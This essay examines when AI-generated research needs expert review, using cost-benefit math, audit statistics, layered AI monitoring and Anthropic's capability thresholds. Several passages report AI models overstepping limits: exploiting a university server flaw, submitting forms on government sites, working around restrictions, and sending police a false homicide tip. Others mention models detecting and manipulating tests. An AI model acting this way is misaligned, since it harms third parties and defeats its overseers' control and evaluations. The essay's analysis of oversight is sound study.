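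Reviewers can lower that threshold by looking for fatal errors first. If it takes one hour to reject a bad answer and ten to confirm a good one, including the literature search, the average review takes about 1.6 hours. A good result then needs to be worth only 24 hours of reviewers' time.

No single accuracy makes AI output safe to use without review, because the decision also depends on L, the number of hours a mistake would waste. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems in First Proof's October batch. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and a two-hour check catches 80% of its errors. The check prevents an average loss of 0.08L, so skipping it saves time on average if L is less than 25 hours. A mathematician who only wants to know whether a lemma is worth an afternoon's work can skip the check. If she plans to spend 1,000 hours on a project that depends on the lemma, the check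 prevents an average loss of 80 hours.

The formula also assumes that the same person does the checking and bears the harm from errors. Someone who sends curl an unverified vulnerability report loses almost nothing if it is wrong, so skipping the check is in the sender's interest at nearly any value of p. Two existing rules put some of the burden back on the sender. Curl asks reporters to explain the harm in their own words, and STOC 2027 requires a video in which an author explains the paper.

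### How little a small sample says about p

Nine successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval for p from roughly 56% to nearly 100%. At the low end, a perfect check is worth doing if a mistake costs more than about twice as much as the check, but at the high end a mistake would have to cost about 400 times as much. A mathematician can't tell from ten problems which of these situations she is in.

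Someone who has to decide despite the uncertainty can use the expected value of p. If every value of p seemed equally likely beforehand, nine successes in ten attempts give an expected value of (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 83%. The expected failure rate is then about 17%, compared with 10% in the sample.

Ruling out rare failures takes far more evidence. If a system fails 1% of the time, the chance that n random audits are all clean is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% only at n = 299. So it takes about 300 clean audits to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If one audit finds a failure, it takes about 470 in total. Even a system that fails only 0.5% of the time has just a 22% chance of getting through 300 audits without a failure.

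These figures assume that the auditors catch every error. If they miss 20%, they need about 375 clean audits.

A company that makes thousands of small code changes could do 300 audits, but most research fields couldn't. First Proof's June refereeing took about a day and a half of expert time per solution, so 300 audits would take 450 working days. They would also require thirty batches of problems, and the organisers managed three in 2026. Each later output that skips review saves one check, so the audits would save expert time overall only after about 300 more outputs of the same kind.

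Benchmarks cost less than expert review, but people usually quote the results at the wrong level of reliability. METR's headline time horizons, for example, are the task lengths at which agents succeed only 50% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends the 80% horizon, which is always much shorter, as a better guide to how much work an agent can do without review.

Even at the 80% horizon, a model fails one task in five. If the odds of success fall as a power of task length, and the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about eight minutes. Extrapolating this far is unreliable, and replacing the estimate would require many tests on tasks of about that length.

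### Why past audits may not cover new tasks

People tend to delegate harder work to a system once they trust it. Suppose a system never fails on easy tasks but fails on 5% of hard ones, and auditors check its work on 290 easy tasks and ten hard ones. They would have a 60% chance of finding no failures, and that result would seem to rule out a failure rate above 1%. If users then gave the system equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, it would fail on 2.5% of them.

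The system can also change before experts finish auditing it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, but an audit takes experts 450 working days. An audit of the old model is some evidence about the new one, but nobody knows how much to discount it.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Auditors can reduce this problem by sampling real work after the system has finished it, so that nothing marks a task as a test while the system is working. They can also sample hard tasks more heavily and report a separate failure rate for each kind of task.

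### Expert review of everything

Expert review of every output makes most sense when good outputs are rare, when nobody knows how rare they are, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. It is also the only policy under which someone routinely checks whether a result answers the intended question and who deserves credit for it. The reviews also create the record of successes and failures that any policy with less review would need.

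Anthropic has adopted such a rule for its own safety claims. Once its models reach its threshold for automated research, at least one outside expert with no stake in the outcome has to review its risk reports. It also advises that, at that stage, analyses of threats from AI meet very high standards of evidence, because AI systems may have done much of the analysis and could have manipulated it.

Requiring experts to review every output creates a queue, which tempts them to hurry. Suppose that 200 outputs arrive, 20 of them bad, and an expert has time to read either 100 carefully, catching 80% of the bad ones, or all 200 quickly, catching 50%. If users would rely on the unread outputs anyway, quick reading is better, because ten bad outputs get through instead of twelve. If the institution holds back unread outputs, careful reading is better, because only two get through. A rule that experts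 must review everything therefore protects users only if work is held back until an expert has reviewed it, which means settling for fewer results.

### AI review with sampled audits

A policy that takes less expert time is to have AI models read everything and experts read only what the models flag, plus a random sample of the rest. Anthropic's policy page still includes a 2024 plan for monitoring misuse of its models in this way (Anthropic, 2026). A small model would scan all the text, a stronger one would analyse anything suspicious, and difficult cases would go to human reviewers.

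The same design could apply to research. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad. A cheap model flags 80 of the bad outputs and 90 of the good ones. A stronger model checks these 170 and sends 72 of the bad ones and nine of the good ones to an expert, who catches every error. The expert has read only 81 outputs. The remaining 919 include 28 bad ones, so the share of bad outputs has fallen from 10% to 3%.

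Twenty of those 28 errors never reached the stronger model, so improving that model wouldn't catch them. Auditors would also miss them if they looked only at flagged outputs, so they have to sample from the outputs that passed. A random sample of 100 would contain about three of the errors, enough to reveal a problem.

Sampling is a poor way to filter out mistakes. Checking a random 5% of outputs prevents 5% of the loss for 5% of the cost, so in the decision model, either checking everything or checking nothing is always at least as good. Sampling is useful mainly for measuring p and noticing when it has changed. On average, an institution that audits 5% of its outputs will rely on 19 bad ones before it catches the first. A lower failure rate spreads those 19 over more outputs but doesn't reduce their number. This may be acceptable for data analyses that researchers can rerun, but not where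 one mistake could do permanent damage.

The layers can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. One precaution is to regularly plant known errors in the work being checked and count how many are flagged. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, but they would quickly reveal a check that had stopped working.

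This policy makes the most sense when there are many outputs, mistakes do moderate harm, and the models make different errors. In mathematics, different models often miss the same mistakes, so the second layer may catch fewer of them than it does in the example.

### Autonomy where a machine can check the result

When a program can verify a result, C and m are both close to zero, at least for the property the program checks. An expert therefore doesn't have to read each attempt. *FrontierMath Erdős* works this way and accepts only Lean proofs and disproofs.

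This rule saves a lot of expert time, because an expert needs to check a statement carefully only once, however many times AI systems try to prove it. If an expert spends 20 hours making sure that a statement is faithful and AI systems then make 10,000 attempts to prove it, the review comes to about seven seconds per attempt. Failed attempts use computing time but no additional expert time.

The rule suits problems that researchers can specify completely beforehand. It would have excluded much of this field's most valued work, such as choosing a good definition or explaining why a theorem is true. An AI system could work on those too, but an expert would have to judge the results.

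### Good output does not justify freedom to act

A mechanical check covers the result but not what the system did to get it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models exploited a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on data or on their own tools. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic attributes most of this behaviour to persistence, meaning the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

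In one evaluation, an AI model got an error from a university's public analysis tool. The model found a flaw in the university's server, used the flaw to run commands there, and completed its calculations. Someone who checked only the calculations would have had no reason to object.

The decision model needs another term for this. Let a be the chance that a run includes a harmful action, and A the damage the action does. This risk reduces the value of both checked and unchecked use by aA, because reviewing the output afterwards doesn't undo the action. An agent could do more harm than good even with p = 100%.

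Lowering aA takes different precautions, such as limiting what the agent can reach or asking a person to approve irreversible steps. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A research agent without internet access can't search the literature, so it will probably rediscover more old results. Giving it a stored copy of the literature would partly solve this problem.

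Recording an agent's actions helps only if someone reads the records in time. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working on example tasks. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September. On the day Anthropic published its report, American officials said they now require AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with such incidents, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

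Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed in July and September. Estimating how often such incidents happen would require knowing how many runs had none. But the cases do show that a system can be good at its task and still take actions nobody wanted.

### How AI companies use capability thresholds

AI companies also have to decide how much protection their own models need. They can't wait for a catastrophe to measure L, so they use a model's capabilities as a proxy for the harm it could cause. Anthropic's policy lists capability thresholds and the safeguards the company plans at each.

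One threshold concerns the automation of research and development. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the baseline rate. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations. Both baselines are for progress without significant help from AI. The second condition also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

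Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years would give an 81-fold gain, so doubling the rate means gaining roughly that much in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

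When the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI-development activity and have AI models search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of how its models behave, and better internal attempts to defeat its safeguards. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone.

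Anthropic's policy was more rigid until February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company had pledged to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be sure the model would be safe. One executive said the pledge made little sense if competitors raced ahead. A fixed trigger is easier for outsiders to enforce, but it gives the company a strong reason to conclude that a model has not reached the threshold. A flexible response weakens that incentive but leaves the company freer to do too little.

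### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's evidence had been getting weaker for months. In February 2026 it wrote that confidently ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. In May, METR reviewed the company's case that the risk from automated research was low and did not think the evidence adequately supported it. By August, models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests, so those tests could no longer measure further improvement.

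Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. The company's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible.

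METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

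METR's estimate from benchmark scores up to October was 1.9. Brinsa notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the distribution of test task difficulty, and that METR found most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A threshold of two is well inside that range.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a lower figure for the acceleration, about 1.4. As Rodriguez explains on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability, which the lower figure allows for. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, rather than on the public benchmark scores. He added that newer unreleased models had made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump. Ord's reading is reasonable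 for the public data, but outsiders can't test it against the evidence METR relied on most.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had already been crossed. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was not certain of this. The next day, it announced in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, because the filing was about the company's research as a whole, not just that model.

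Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. It also kept METR from publishing some material, including its forecasts. Expectations can justify safeguards earlier than measurements can, but they are harder for outsiders to check.

### Why underestimating ability is just as dangerous

The usual danger in ordinary research is that a score overstates an AI's ability and people rely on wrong work. A score that understates ability can do as much damage when a company uses it to choose safeguards, because the company then adds them too late or not at all.

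A success rate based on single attempts can overstate a model's usefulness to someone who expects a dependable assistant and greatly understate the danger from an attacker. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 30% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. It is far too unreliable for someone who needs the first answer to be right. But an attacker who can try ten times and see which attempt works will succeed 97% of the time.

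Anthropic made a mistake of this kind when it ran some of its safety tests without basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step, as it acknowledged in 2024. It believed there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models. Tests of public models also don't cover the stronger ones that companies use internally.

Delay has a similar effect. Benchmark scores improve only after the research behind them is finished, and Anthropic has admitted that it failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred. If confirming that the rate of progress has doubled takes six months, a year's worth of progress at the old rate happens in the meantime.

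Overestimating ability also does harm, because unneeded safeguards slow useful work and repeated false alarms make people less willing to act on a real one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold that it technically had not. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count.

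The decision model can help here because it doesn't require certainty that a threshold has been crossed. If Anthropic had put the chance at 45% in August, safeguards costing less than 45% of the harm they would prevent after a real crossing would have been worth adopting then. The difference between 1.97 and 2 would hardly have affected that calculation.
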